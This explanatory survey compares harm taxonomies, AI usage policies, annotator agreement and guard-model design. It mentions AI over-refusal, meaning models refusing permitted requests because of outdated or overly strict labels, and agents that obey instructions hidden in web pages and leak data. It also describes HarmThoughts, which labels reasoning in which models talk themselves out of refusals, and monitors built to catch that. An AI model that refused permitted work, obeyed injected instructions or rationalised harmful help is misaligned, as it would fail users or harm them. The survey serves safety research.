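The policies agreed on broad headings much more than on details. All of them prohibited harassment, which the taxonomy divides into 11 behaviours such as bullying, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no company named more than six of these. Nearly all the policies had rules that fit under "celebrating suffering", but Cohere's was about belittling victims, Mistral's about denying events such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek's and Baidu's about whitewashing wars of aggression.

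Other harms appeared in only one or two companies' policies. Stability AI, which makes image generators, was the only company to name non-consensual nudity. DeepSeek and Baidu were the only ones to name disruption of social order, which reflects Chinese regulation. Both companies' policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's rules for generative AI. No company mentioned harm to workers' rights or job quality, although the US executive order on AI at the time did.

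A policy can forbid a harm without naming it. Mistral, for example, had no specific rules on societal harms such as political manipulation and relied on a broad ban on illegal content. Counting named risks therefore overstates the differences in what companies prohibited, and it doesn't measure what their models refused.

### Company policies now

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of five providers as of November 2025. Of 15 broad types of rule, Anthropic's terms contained all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Only four types appeared in all five: rules on illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform.

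The ranking is partly circular. Davidson and colleagues started from Anthropic's terms because those were the most comprehensive, and took their headings from Anthropic and OpenAI. A comparison that started from DeepSeek's terms would probably have produced a smaller gap.

Policies can also change quickly. Starting in late 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made at least 20,000 sexualised images of real women and children within about two weeks. Davidson and colleagues found no specific clause on non-consensual intimate images of adults in the terms of xAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, bans both the images and tools designed to produce them. OpenAI's current policy, in force since 20 November, also bans non-consensual intimate content. One company named this harm in 2024, and the policies of at least two others now include it.

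The two companies still differ on consensual sexual content between adults. Anthropic prohibits depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes, and erotic chats. OpenAI has no general ban on sexual material for adults, though it prohibits sexual violence, any sexualisation of minors, and showing sexual content to minors.

Even without a ban, ChatGPT may still refuse some of what adults ask it to write. OpenAI's usage policies govern users, while a separate document, the Model Spec, covers its models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. The early 2025 version treated erotica as sensitive content that a model could produce in some contexts, according to the blogger thezvi's summary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A dataset builder who worked only from the usage policy would miss that condition.

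The companies split differently on political persuasion. OpenAI bans political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale. A candidate may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but a campaign may not use it to write emails tailored to different groups of voters, even if the emails are truthful and a human checks each one.

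Anthropic has moved towards rules about deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes gathering the rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites from sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation into one new section that covers both political and commercial campaigns. Most of this was reorganisation, since the policy already banned the conduct. But Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic also dropped its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Anthropic's policy therefore appears to allow honest, clearly attributed emails tailored to different groups of voters, while OpenAI's plainly forbids them.

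The important change to OpenAI's rule on tailored advice is who has to comply. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes the October 2025 policy, which prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The current version prohibits building or offering AI tools that provide such advice to others, so it doesn't apply to someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash.

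Anthropic requires a qualified person to review individual medical, legal or financial advice before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the recipient must know that AI was involved. General information is exempt, so Claude can explain how a drug works without a doctor's review. The policy is less clear about a person who asks Claude for advice on their own dose, because the requirement seems to have been written for people who advise others.

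Neither policy tells the model to refuse medical questions. Yet CatQA's headings, copied from older policies, still include tailored financial advice. A model trained to refuse everything under that heading would now refuse some requests that it should answer by the standards of the company whose policy supplied the heading.

### One question under seven sets of rules

One WildChat user asked, "how do people smoke meth?" Suppose a model gives a short factual answer with health warnings. The verdicts below are interpretations of the written rules, except in the last row, which gives the labels two models assigned to the user's intent.

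| Rules | Where the question falls | What the rules cover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing drug crimes; description is allowed | Probably acceptable |
| Llama Guard 3 | Non-violent crimes | Enabling, encouraging or endorsing drug crimes, including use | Unclear |
| AEGIS | Controlled substances | Encouraging or assisting consumption, including of alcohol and tobacco | Probably a violation if the answer has practical detail |
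| OpenAI's Moderation API | Illicit acts | Advice or instructions for an illicit act | A violation if the answer reads as instructions |
| OpenAI's usage policy | Illicit activities, goods or services | Use of the service for any of these | Unclear |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Illegal activity | Illegally making, acquiring, selling or distributing drugs, plus any other breach of the law | Probably acceptable |
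| Berlin and Swanda's specification | Non-violent crime | Helping with crime; a listed edge case treats a question about software piracy as informational | Opus 4.6: no criminal intent; GPT-5.4: criminal intent |

All seven sets of rules have a category for the question. The category varies, but most of the uncertainty is about when information becomes assistance. Anthropic's policy also differs in scope because its clause on drugs doesn't mention using them.

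AILuminate and Llama Guard 3 have almost identical lists of drug, property and financial crimes. AILuminate's definition has an extra sentence that allows a response to describe a crime. That sentence could change whether an annotator marks the answer to this question safe or unsafe.

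## How far do annotators agree on what is harmful?

Annotators who work from the same list of harms still disagree about what is harmful. Ji and colleagues report that the BeaverTails annotators, who shared 14 categories and written notes, agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. This is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label.

### Correcting for luck

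Some of that agreement would happen even if nobody read the items. Two people who labelled by coin flip would match half the time, and two people who each called a random 95% of items safe would match about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

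In BeaverTails, 55.36% of the labels are "unsafe". If every annotator used that label at the same rate, two of them would both say "unsafe" by chance on 0.5536 × 0.5536 = 30.6% of items, and both say "safe" on 0.4464 × 0.4464 = 19.9%. Chance agreement (p_e) is therefore about 0.506. With the published agreement of 81.68%, kappa is (0.817 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or about 0.63. This is an illustration, since real annotators differ in how often they say "unsafe" and the published figure may not be a simple average over pairs of people.

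Kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement, as Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) point out in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers. A kappa of 0.63 means that the annotators disagreed 37% as often as they would have by chance.

Annotators agreed much less when they ranked answers. They agreed 62.39% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless, where random choices would agree about 50% of the time. The rule that safe answers always outrank unsafe ones should settle some of the harmlessness comparisons in advance, so agreement on the rest is presumably lower. Training uses these rankings as well as the safety labels, so part of the signal about which answer is safer is close to noise.

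Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when annotators agree on most items, if one label is rare. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the October 2026 study of seven open models, two people checked 1,050 prompt-response pairs. They agreed on 92.57%, eleven percentage points more than the BeaverTails annotators, but their kappa was only 0.664. One person flagged 161 pairs as harmful and the other flagged 103, so they would have agreed on about 78% of the pairs by chance.

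The lower number reflects real disagreement. The counts imply that both annotators flagged 93 pairs and that only one flagged another 78, so they agreed on just 54% of the pairs that at least one of them flagged. The high raw agreement comes mostly from the many answers that neither annotator found harmful.

### Why the published figures can't be ranked

Two other studies fall at the ends of the usual range. *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 100 prompts that almost any model should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Three trained annotators labelled 3,000 responses from 15 models, using guidelines revised over several rounds of testing. All three gave the same label to 92% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two annotators, was 0.83.

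To find hard cases for *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a set of classifiers on WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and kept the prompts that the classifiers gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. Six university students wrote what they thought each user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. On the 225 prompts that more than one student rated, agreement between the students (kappa) was 0.55 after the researchers reduced the scale to safe and harmful.

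Language models disagree too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items.

| Study | Items | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | One weak model's answers to red-team questions | More than 70 crowdworkers | 81.68% raw; kappa about 0.63 by the calculation above |
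| Vidgen and colleagues | 15 models' answers to plainly dangerous prompts | Three trained annotators | 92% unanimous; Fleiss' kappa 0.83 |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety* | Seven models' answers to a mix of prompts | Two people | 92.57% raw; kappa 0.66 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Prompts that classifiers found hard | Six students | Kappa 0.55 |
| Oesterling and colleagues | BeaverTails items on drugs and weapons | Five language models | 80% to 90% raw for each pair |

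Much of the gap between the students and Vidgen's team probably comes from the items they labelled rather than from the annotators' skill. *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* contains clear-cut prompts by design, while the students saw only prompts that had already proved difficult for a classifier. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety test in 13 language settings, shows a similar effect within a single study. Individual annotators matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time on responses that the researchers had written to be close to the line between safe and unsafe.

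Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Ji and colleagues had people, GPT-4 and a guard model judge four chatbots, the judges disagreed more about the two less safe chatbots. A clear refusal is easy to label, so annotators will tend to agree more as models get better at refusing, even if the annotators don't improve.

Agreement also depends on the answer options. When annotators for *SalamahBench* (2026), a test of Arabic models, chose between two safety labels, they agreed on 85.83% of 1,440 responses, with a kappa of 0.714. With three labels, agreement on the same responses fell to 78.12% and kappa to 0.598. Ferrao's students could discard prompts that were too ambiguous to judge, and the researchers removed 11.4% of the raw annotations, mostly for this reason. The students' kappa of 0.55 therefore excludes some of the hardest cases.

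Oesterling and colleagues argue that people would disagree more than their models did, because earlier studies found that models agree with each other more than people do. This isn't obvious on BeaverTails, where human annotators disagreed on about 18% of items, within the models' range of 10% to 20%, although the human figure covers the whole dataset. The five models were also fairly weak by current standards (GPT-4o, its smaller version and three small Qwen models), so their range is weak evidence of how much the models that developers would use as annotators today would disagree.

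The students often disagreed, as the modest kappa shows, but training on their labels still improved a classifier slightly. Their labels differed from the original WildGuardMix labels on 27.5% of prompts, with changes in both directions. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on each set and compared average F1 scores on separate tests. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels, and adding the students' descriptions of what users wanted raised it to 0.822.

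### Prompt labels against whole exchanges

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety* also compared the prompts' original labels with its own labels for the whole exchanges. The two matched 50.46% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. This is the lowest kappa in this literature, but it doesn't measure agreement between annotators judging the same thing. On the 1,050 pairs that people checked, the prompt labels matched the two annotators' verdicts 61% and 57% of the time, so the mismatch doesn't come from the language model that labelled the full set.

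Most of the mismatches are malicious prompts that received safe answers, so they don't imply annotator error. The prompt labels also mix two definitions. In one source dataset, "malicious" means a harmful instruction, while in two others it means prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions that can have harmless content. The injection datasets supplied about 2,660 of the 3,178 malicious prompts. A kappa of 0.06 is therefore poor evidence of how much people disagree about harm.

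### Which prompts and which people?

To study disagreement, researchers need many people to rate the same items. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. They chose 150 of these, strongly favoring the middle of the range. Ratings varied most for prompts in the moderate to fairly harmful range. One prompt that divided people was a question about which tools academic papers most often document in self-harm incidents.

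Features of the prompts, such as the kind of harmful act and the values at stake, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. People gave higher ratings to prompts that involved crime, self-harm or harm to children, and lower ratings to prompts about psychological or social harm. This is mostly variation between prompts' average ratings, so it doesn't explain why two people rate the same prompt differently.

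Li and colleagues tested whether annotators' traits, including demographics, moral values and empathy, predicted their ratings. People who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more, tended to give higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own. Together, the traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed them to interact (for example, politics mattered more among people who had experienced online abuse).

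Those numbers are small. A developer who recruited a perfectly balanced panel of annotators would have a fairer process, but still could not predict from someone's age, politics and education how they would rate a given prompt.

A person's own past ratings predict their other ratings better than group averages do. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ratings for 100 prompts and asked it to predict a person's ratings for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 25 points out of 100 when it was given the whole group's average ratings, and by about 20 points when it was given the person's own ratings, a reduction of 23%. GPT-5 did about equally well. A written summary of the person's values helped less, with an error of 23 points.

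Some of this improvement may have little to do with values. One person might never go above 60 on a 100-point scale while another often gives 100, and a model given 100 of a person's ratings can learn how that person uses the scale. A yes-or-no question about whether a chatbot should answer would remove some of these differences. The study covers only English prompts and American annotators, so it doesn't measure how much people from different countries disagree.

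### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Annotators can give an answer the same label for different reasons. In the earlier example, the question "how do people smoke meth?" is answered with a few facts and a health warning. One annotator might mark the answer unsafe because they skimmed it and missed the warning. Another might do so because the guidelines don't say whether a factual description counts as assistance. A third might read everything and understand the rule, but think that a chatbot shouldn't discuss drug use at all. Better quality control would fix only the first label, and a clearer definition would fix only the second. For the third, someone has to decide whose view the model should follow.

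Datasets rarely contain enough information to tell these cases apart. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators don't usually record which guideline they relied on for an item. Asking them to explain their decisions costs more and isn't fully reliable, because people often misreport how they reached a decision.

Oesterling and colleagues tried to infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone. Their method reduces a text to the concepts that appear in it, such as ammunition or a model changing the subject, then searches for simple combinations of concepts that reproduce the annotator's labels. To test this, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference.

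They then applied it to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. The annotators were supposed to judge only the model's response. Some seem to have misread the task and judged the whole conversation, since they marked it unsafe when the user said something harmful but the model responded safely. Others marked a response unsafe because the model changed the subject without objecting to what the user had said, or because it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't clearly cover either case.

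The evidence that annotators disagree because of their values is weaker. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the model replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The split could reflect different views about misinformation or different readings of the instructions, which never said whether changing the subject was good enough. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules and different values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a rule usually means choosing between values.

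*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines whether annotators noticed the same things. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts in which three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the posts they disagreed on were split between hate speech and offensive, with no one choosing normal. On those posts, annotators who chose different labels highlighted about as many of the same words as annotators who chose the same label.

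This suggests that people read the posts properly but drew the line in different places. It doesn't show why. Muhumuza and colleagues note that with three annotators per post and no information about who they are, cultural differences can't be separated from personal quirks, and some of the 2–1 splits could still be mistakes. Many of these splits would also be recorded as agreement on a form that labels both hateful and offensive posts unsafe.

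The direction of disagreement can also help explain its cause. The counts in the October 2026 audit imply that one annotator alone flagged 68 pairs and the other alone flagged 10. Random slips would probably have been more evenly divided, so the annotators likely disagreed mainly because one had a lower threshold for harm.

### One rule or many opinions?

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two main approaches to annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, researchers give annotators detailed rules and ask them to set their own opinions aside. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for those opinions and keep the range of answers, as advocates of pluralistic labelling also want.

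The best evidence that detailed guidelines increase agreement comes from their experiment. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. A short definition of hate speech was no better than none, with a kappa of 0.15. Because all the groups labelled the same tweets, the difficulty of the items can't explain the difference.

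The third group matters most for harm taxonomies because many taxonomies define a category in a sentence or two. If the result for tweets also holds for chatbot conversations, annotators given a short definition may apply their own views while the dataset appears to apply a common standard. Cisco's comparison between a paragraph and a long specification suggests the same is true of language models.

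The argument for prescriptive rules is that a chatbot has to handle a request one way, even if 40% of annotators would refuse it and the rest would answer it. A developer with a policy needs labels that follow it, and disagreements between annotators then help reveal either a careless annotator or a gap in the rules. If the developer publishes its rules, outsiders can also see what it decided and object.

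Critics reply that this agreement comes partly from the rulebook, because whoever wrote it settled the contentious cases for everyone. The tweets themselves were no less contentious than before. Röttger and colleagues accept that settling cases this way can exclude the views of marginalised people. Rules also can't remove judgement entirely. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts can disagree even when they apply criminal law, which has far more detailed definitions than a safety dataset.

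Supporters of keeping the spread of annotators' labels say it contains real information. A prompt that 95% of people find harmful differs from one that splits them evenly, but a model trained on single verdicts learns to treat them alike. In the HateXplain study, a classifier trained on majority labels averaged 71% confidence on the hateful-or-offensive cases it got wrong. One trained to imitate individual annotators averaged 50%, so its confidence was a much better guide to when a person should check the result.

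But it wasn't more accurate. On posts that had divided the annotators, it was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the majority-vote classifier and 57.7% for the one trained on the proportions of votes. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem has to be fixed when people label the data. However, "right" appears to mean matching the majority, which would make the test a little unfair to the alternatives, because a classifier that had faithfully learned a minority's view would score lower. The version that imitated individuals also averaged their predictions at the end, which may have obscured the minority views again.

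There is also a practical objection to keeping the spread of annotators' opinions. A representative spread requires dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, but safety datasets usually have only a few. With three votes per item, the spread a developer keeps will be mostly noise.

The prescriptive approach is better for deciding what a model refuses, because someone has to choose a rule and it's better to choose it openly. Descriptive ratings are more useful before and after that choice. A few hundred prompts with many ratings each, as in *PLURIHARMS*, can show a policy team which rules will be controversial and which users will find the model too strict.

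### What a majority vote discards

Many safety datasets are built by giving annotators brief definitions, collecting a few labels per item, and keeping the most common one. Vidgen and colleagues had detailed guidelines but also used majority labels, so the final data doesn't distinguish the 250 responses on which annotators split 2–1 from the 2,750 on which they all agreed. In a dataset with BeaverTails' level of agreement and exactly three annotators per item, about 27% of the majority labels would leave out a dissenting vote.

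When a majority vote overrules a dissenting annotator, it removes an error if the dissenter made a mistake. If the rules were unclear, the vote hides a gap that would have been easy to fix, and the next batch of annotators will have the same problem. If the dissenter belongs to a group that sees some harm more clearly than others do, the vote discards that knowledge, and will keep doing so for as long as the group is a minority among the annotators. In the DICES dataset, Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered some responses unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. Their method identified distinct rules behind these differences more often for the smaller groups.

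They suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that a response counts as unsafe if any group's rules flag it. This would protect people whose concerns the majority overlooks, but it can only make the standard stricter. Their method treats everything as safe until some concept makes it unsafe, so it cannot represent annotators who think the majority is too cautious. A majority vote also discards their dissent, and a model trained on the result may refuse requests that a substantial minority of annotators thought it should answer.

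## How do the number and overlap of categories change the labels?

BeaverTails labels an item unsafe if an annotator ticks any harm category, so the label depends on how many categories are on the checklist. With each extra category, the annotator can flag harm that the others miss, but also has one more chance to flag something harmless.

### Fourteen chances to be wrong

Suppose an annotator wrongly ticks any given category on a harmless item with probability e, and the errors are independent. The annotator leaves one category blank with probability 1 − e, and leaves all k of them blank with probability (1 − e)^k. A single wrong tick makes the item unsafe, so the chance of flagging a harmless item is:

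P = 1 − (1 − e)^k

The table applies this formula to four lists, as if annotators used each of them with an any-category rule. (AILuminate and SORRY-Bench are really tests, so their figures are hypothetical.)

| List | Categories | Harmless items flagged, at 1% error per category | Error per category that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 | 11% | 0.43% |
| BeaverTails | 14 | 13% | 0.37% |
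| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | 17% | 0.27% |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 36% | 0.12% |

In practice, errors are correlated, which lowers these totals. For example, someone who misreads a question about recognising a phishing email might tick both fraud and privacy, which makes two wrong ticks but only one wrong label. Whatever the correlation, P must lie between e and k × e, which is 1% to 14% for 14 categories. The 13% from the independent case is therefore close to the maximum.

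Errors also cluster on certain prompts, since annotators don't mislabel plainly harmless ones such as cake recipes. Suppose that 10% of harmless items are borderline, that each category has a 10% error rate on those items, and that annotators make no mistakes on the rest. The average error per category is still 1%, but a 14-category list flags 7.7% of harmless items instead of 13%. All of the flagged items are borderline, and they make up 77% of the borderline group. With 44 categories, that share rises to 99%. Clustering reduces the total number of false alarms, but those that remain fall on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, where over-refusal is already most likely.

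The same rule makes annotators less likely to miss harm. If the phishing email fits fraud, privacy and computer intrusion, and an annotator independently overlooks each of these 20% of the time, the annotator misses all three only 0.8% of the time. A long list of overlapping categories therefore suits a developer who worries more about missed harm than about false alarms.

Overlapping categories can split annotators' votes, so that a harmful item is labeled safe. Suppose one annotator files a phishing email under fraud, another files it under privacy, and a third ticks no category. If the dataset builder takes a majority of the annotators' overall safety labels, the email is unsafe by two votes to one. If the builder takes a majority within each category and labels the email unsafe when any category has a majority, the email is safe because fraud and privacy have only one vote each.

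### Tick everything, pick one, or ask separate questions

Multi-label annotation, in which annotators tick every category that applies, keeps the most information. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations and agent records for training and testing guard models. Of the unsafe examples, 35.17% fell into more than one of the 15 categories, so allowing only one label per example would have left out at least one category for each of them.

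The drawback is that annotators have to agree on a whole set of categories. Mo and colleagues had three language models label every example, and accepted the result only if all three gave the same safety label and the same categories. This settled 62% of the examples, and human annotators decided the rest. Berlin and Swanda found that human annotators don't always tick every category that applies.

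A form that asks for one primary category is quicker to fill in and easier to score than one that allows several. But if annotators file every phishing email under fraud, the privacy count will leave out the emails that also involve privacy, and a developer who relies on the counts may collect more privacy examples of a kind the dataset already has.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents at work, with an average of nine turns each. For each of the 497 unsafe records, annotators answer three separate questions by choosing one primary label for the source of the risk (8 options), one for what the agent did wrong (14 options) and one for the harm that resulted (10 options).

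Li and colleagues chose this design because flat lists often mix different kinds of concept. A list might, for example, have separate categories for prompt injection, unconfirmed actions and privacy harm. If an agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, skips a confirmation step and leaks customer data, all three categories apply, even though the case is clear. With separate questions, each of these facts gets its own label, and 32 labels can describe 1,120 combinations.

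Even with separate questions, two answers to the same question can both be plausible. The phishing email could cause both financial and privacy harm, but the annotator must pick one. Under the ATBench rule, annotators choose the label most central to the main chain of cause and effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss valid secondary interpretations.

ATBench also reverses the order used in BeaverTails. Annotators first decide whether a record is safe, then choose labels only for the unsafe ones. Adding a fifteenth failure mode therefore can't directly make a safe record unsafe, and the formula above doesn't apply. But annotators have no checklist to guide the verdict. The BeaverTails team began with an overall verdict and abandoned it because annotators disagreed too often. A developer could ask for both a verdict and a set of categories, then review the items where the two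 conflict.

Reviewers corrected ATBench's verdicts far less often than its finer labels. When they checked the whole dataset, they changed 5 of the 1,000 verdicts but made 165 corrections to the finer labels. Those corrections affected 129 records, about a quarter of the unsafe ones. The reviewers were checking existing labels, so people who labelled the records from scratch would probably have differed more.

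### Merging categories that occur together

Dataset builders can also reduce overlap by changing the list of categories. GuardZoo draws on nine datasets, including BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, which often had different names for similar categories. Mo and colleagues combined these, for example by joining one dataset's "violence and physical harm" to the BeaverTails category for violence, which left 19 categories. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, leaving 15. The old labels didn't map cleanly onto the new list, so the researchers relabelled the entire collection.

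Categories that often occur together can still mean different things. A request for a hiring rule that screens out older applicants is discriminatory, but it needn't contain any hate speech. Merging discrimination and hate speech into one category doesn't change the safety label, but a developer who wants to treat them differently would then have to label the data again. The AEGIS team split hate from violence for this reason.

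Merging probably does little to reduce false alarms. At 1% error per category, going from 19 categories to 15 would lower the share of harmless items flagged from 17% to 14% if errors were independent. But categories that occur together are the most likely to share errors, so the real reduction is presumably smaller. The merged list also still has a lot of overlap, as the 35% figure shows, because many requests involve more than one harm.

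Mo and colleagues also built RouteGuard, a guard model that limits how many classifiers are run on each conversation. It has five specialised classifiers, each covering a group of categories, and it labels a conversation unsafe if any of the classifiers used detects a violation. A separate model, the router, sends each conversation only to the classifiers that seem relevant, or to none if it looks harmless. RouteGuard was designed to let each classifier learn a narrower task, but the router also reduces the number of chances for a false alarm. The safety labels were hardly more accurate, however. The largest version was right 89.19% of the time, compared with 88.99% for a single classifier trained on the same data.

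### The case for thousands of subcategories

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), by contrast, divides harm very finely. It describes a guard model for prompts, developed by the company Astroware. Astroware wrote 46 policies and divided them into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Many of the subcategories aren't harms. Seventeen of the policies cover only harmless subjects, and the published example of a violence policy has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones.

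Astroware used language models to write training prompts for each subcategory. One of its two main arguments for having so many subcategories is that they improve coverage. A model asked for prompts about violence tends to produce a few typical kinds, so asking separately about each narrow form of violence produces a wider range.

The other argument is that narrow subcategories make it possible to write matched harmless examples. A category as broad as "violence" has no obvious harmless counterpart, but a subcategory on choosing and using accelerants for arson does. A fire investigator's report uses the same words, such as "pour pattern" and "ignition point", for a legitimate purpose. Astroware wrote a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by reacting to alarming words. This seems the stronger argument, because it explains how a finer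 list could reduce false alarms as well as missed harm.

Each training prompt has one primary label from a set of 75, and the deployed model reduces its answer to safe or unsafe. The 2,940 subcategories don't each decide the safety label separately. If a match with any one subcategory were enough to mark a prompt unsafe, and each subcategory had an independent 1% chance of wrongly matching a harmless prompt, practically every harmless prompt would be flagged.

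Astroware acknowledges three risks of dividing harms into narrow subcategories: too few examples in each subcategory, inconsistent boundaries between them, and noisy labels. Its remedies are to set a target number of examples for each subcategory, to record which harmless uses people are most likely to confuse with each harm, and to have another model check the safety labels.

*HaloGuard 1.0* includes no ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect) for the number of subcategories, so it doesn't isolate their effect. The smaller version averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven public tests, compared with 87.0 for the best competing model. But HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its base model, its 1.2 million training prompts and its matched harmless examples. Some of its training prompts were also modelled on the training portions of four of the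 datasets used to test it, which could have raised its scores on those tests.

The case for very fine categories is plausible but untested. A fair test would train the same base model on two equally large sets of prompts, one generated from the 46 policies and the other from the 2,940 subcategories. A further run with the subcategories but without the matched harmless examples would separate the effect of finer categories from the effect of those examples.

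### Finer labels are harder to get right

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods for monitoring models' written reasoning got sharply worse as the labels became finer. They collected 56,931 sentences from the reasoning that four open models wrote before answering, in cases where the models were going along with harmful requests, and gave each sentence one of 16 labels. Training on this data improved the monitoring methods substantially.

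These labels describe steps in reasoning rather than kinds of harm. One is for when the model talks itself out of a refusal, and another is for when it gives a warning but helps anyway. Some labels depend on what comes next. For example, a statement that an activity is illegal gets one label if the model then refuses and another if it helps. Harm categories such as fraud and privacy aren't related in this way, so the result doesn't carry over directly to harm taxonomies.

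The human annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other, so unclear labels probably don't explain most of the monitors' trouble. But the annotators had passed a screening test on similar distinctions. They also labelled 691 sentences from 13 reasoning traces, and Kakkar and colleagues report the same numbers for the material they used to draft the labels. If these were the same sentences, the examples were unusually favourable for agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset, so a monitor trained on it learns partly to imitate Claude.

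The ATBench results are more relevant because one of its questions is about the type of harm. GPT-5.4 had the best F1 score for the safety label (76.7%), and 73.7% of its verdicts were correct. On the unsafe records, it identified the source of the risk 33.6% of the time (12.5% by chance), the type of harm 30.2% of the time (10% by chance) and the failure mode 13.5% of the time (7% by chance). People agreed on 67.3% of failure modes, so unclear category boundaries explain some of the errors, but far from all.

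A classifier can be good at recognising unsafe conversations but worse at naming their categories. On GuardZoo, the strongest single classifier had an F1 score of about 91 for the first task and about 71 for the second. Confusing neighbouring categories matters mainly when a developer treats them differently, for example by blocking one and sending the other to a human reviewer.

### Broad and narrow training data

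A developer who divides harm finely might also train a model on one narrow area at a time. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. They trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs from either general safety data or a single area, then tested them on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak that discourages refusal. The table gives the harm rate, which is the share of test requests that a model answers harmfully, averaged over three training runs.

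| Test requests | Model | Before training | General data | Data from the same area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 24.9% | 42.3% |
| Cybercrime | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.3% | 25.9% | 38.3% |
| Physical harm | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0% | 14.7% | 15.6% |
| Physical harm | Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0% | 27.6% | 25.3% |
| Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Toxicity | Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0% | 8.0% | 9.3% |

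For cybercrime, general data worked much better than cybercrime-specific data, which didn't help the Qwen model at all. For physical harm and toxicity, general and specific data worked about equally well.

The most likely explanation is the amount of data. The cybercrime set had 787 pairs, because Guan and colleagues couldn't find more that met their definition, while all the other sets had 1,500. In their separate experiment on a smaller model, going from 1,000 to 2,000 pairs cut the harm rate from 24.0% to 12.8%. A fair comparison would have limited the general data to 787 pairs too.

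These results therefore show that a narrow category can run out of examples, a practical drawback of fine division, but not that narrow data is worse in itself. The experiments also didn't test whether finer labels hurt a model trained on every category together, which is how most developers would use a taxonomy.

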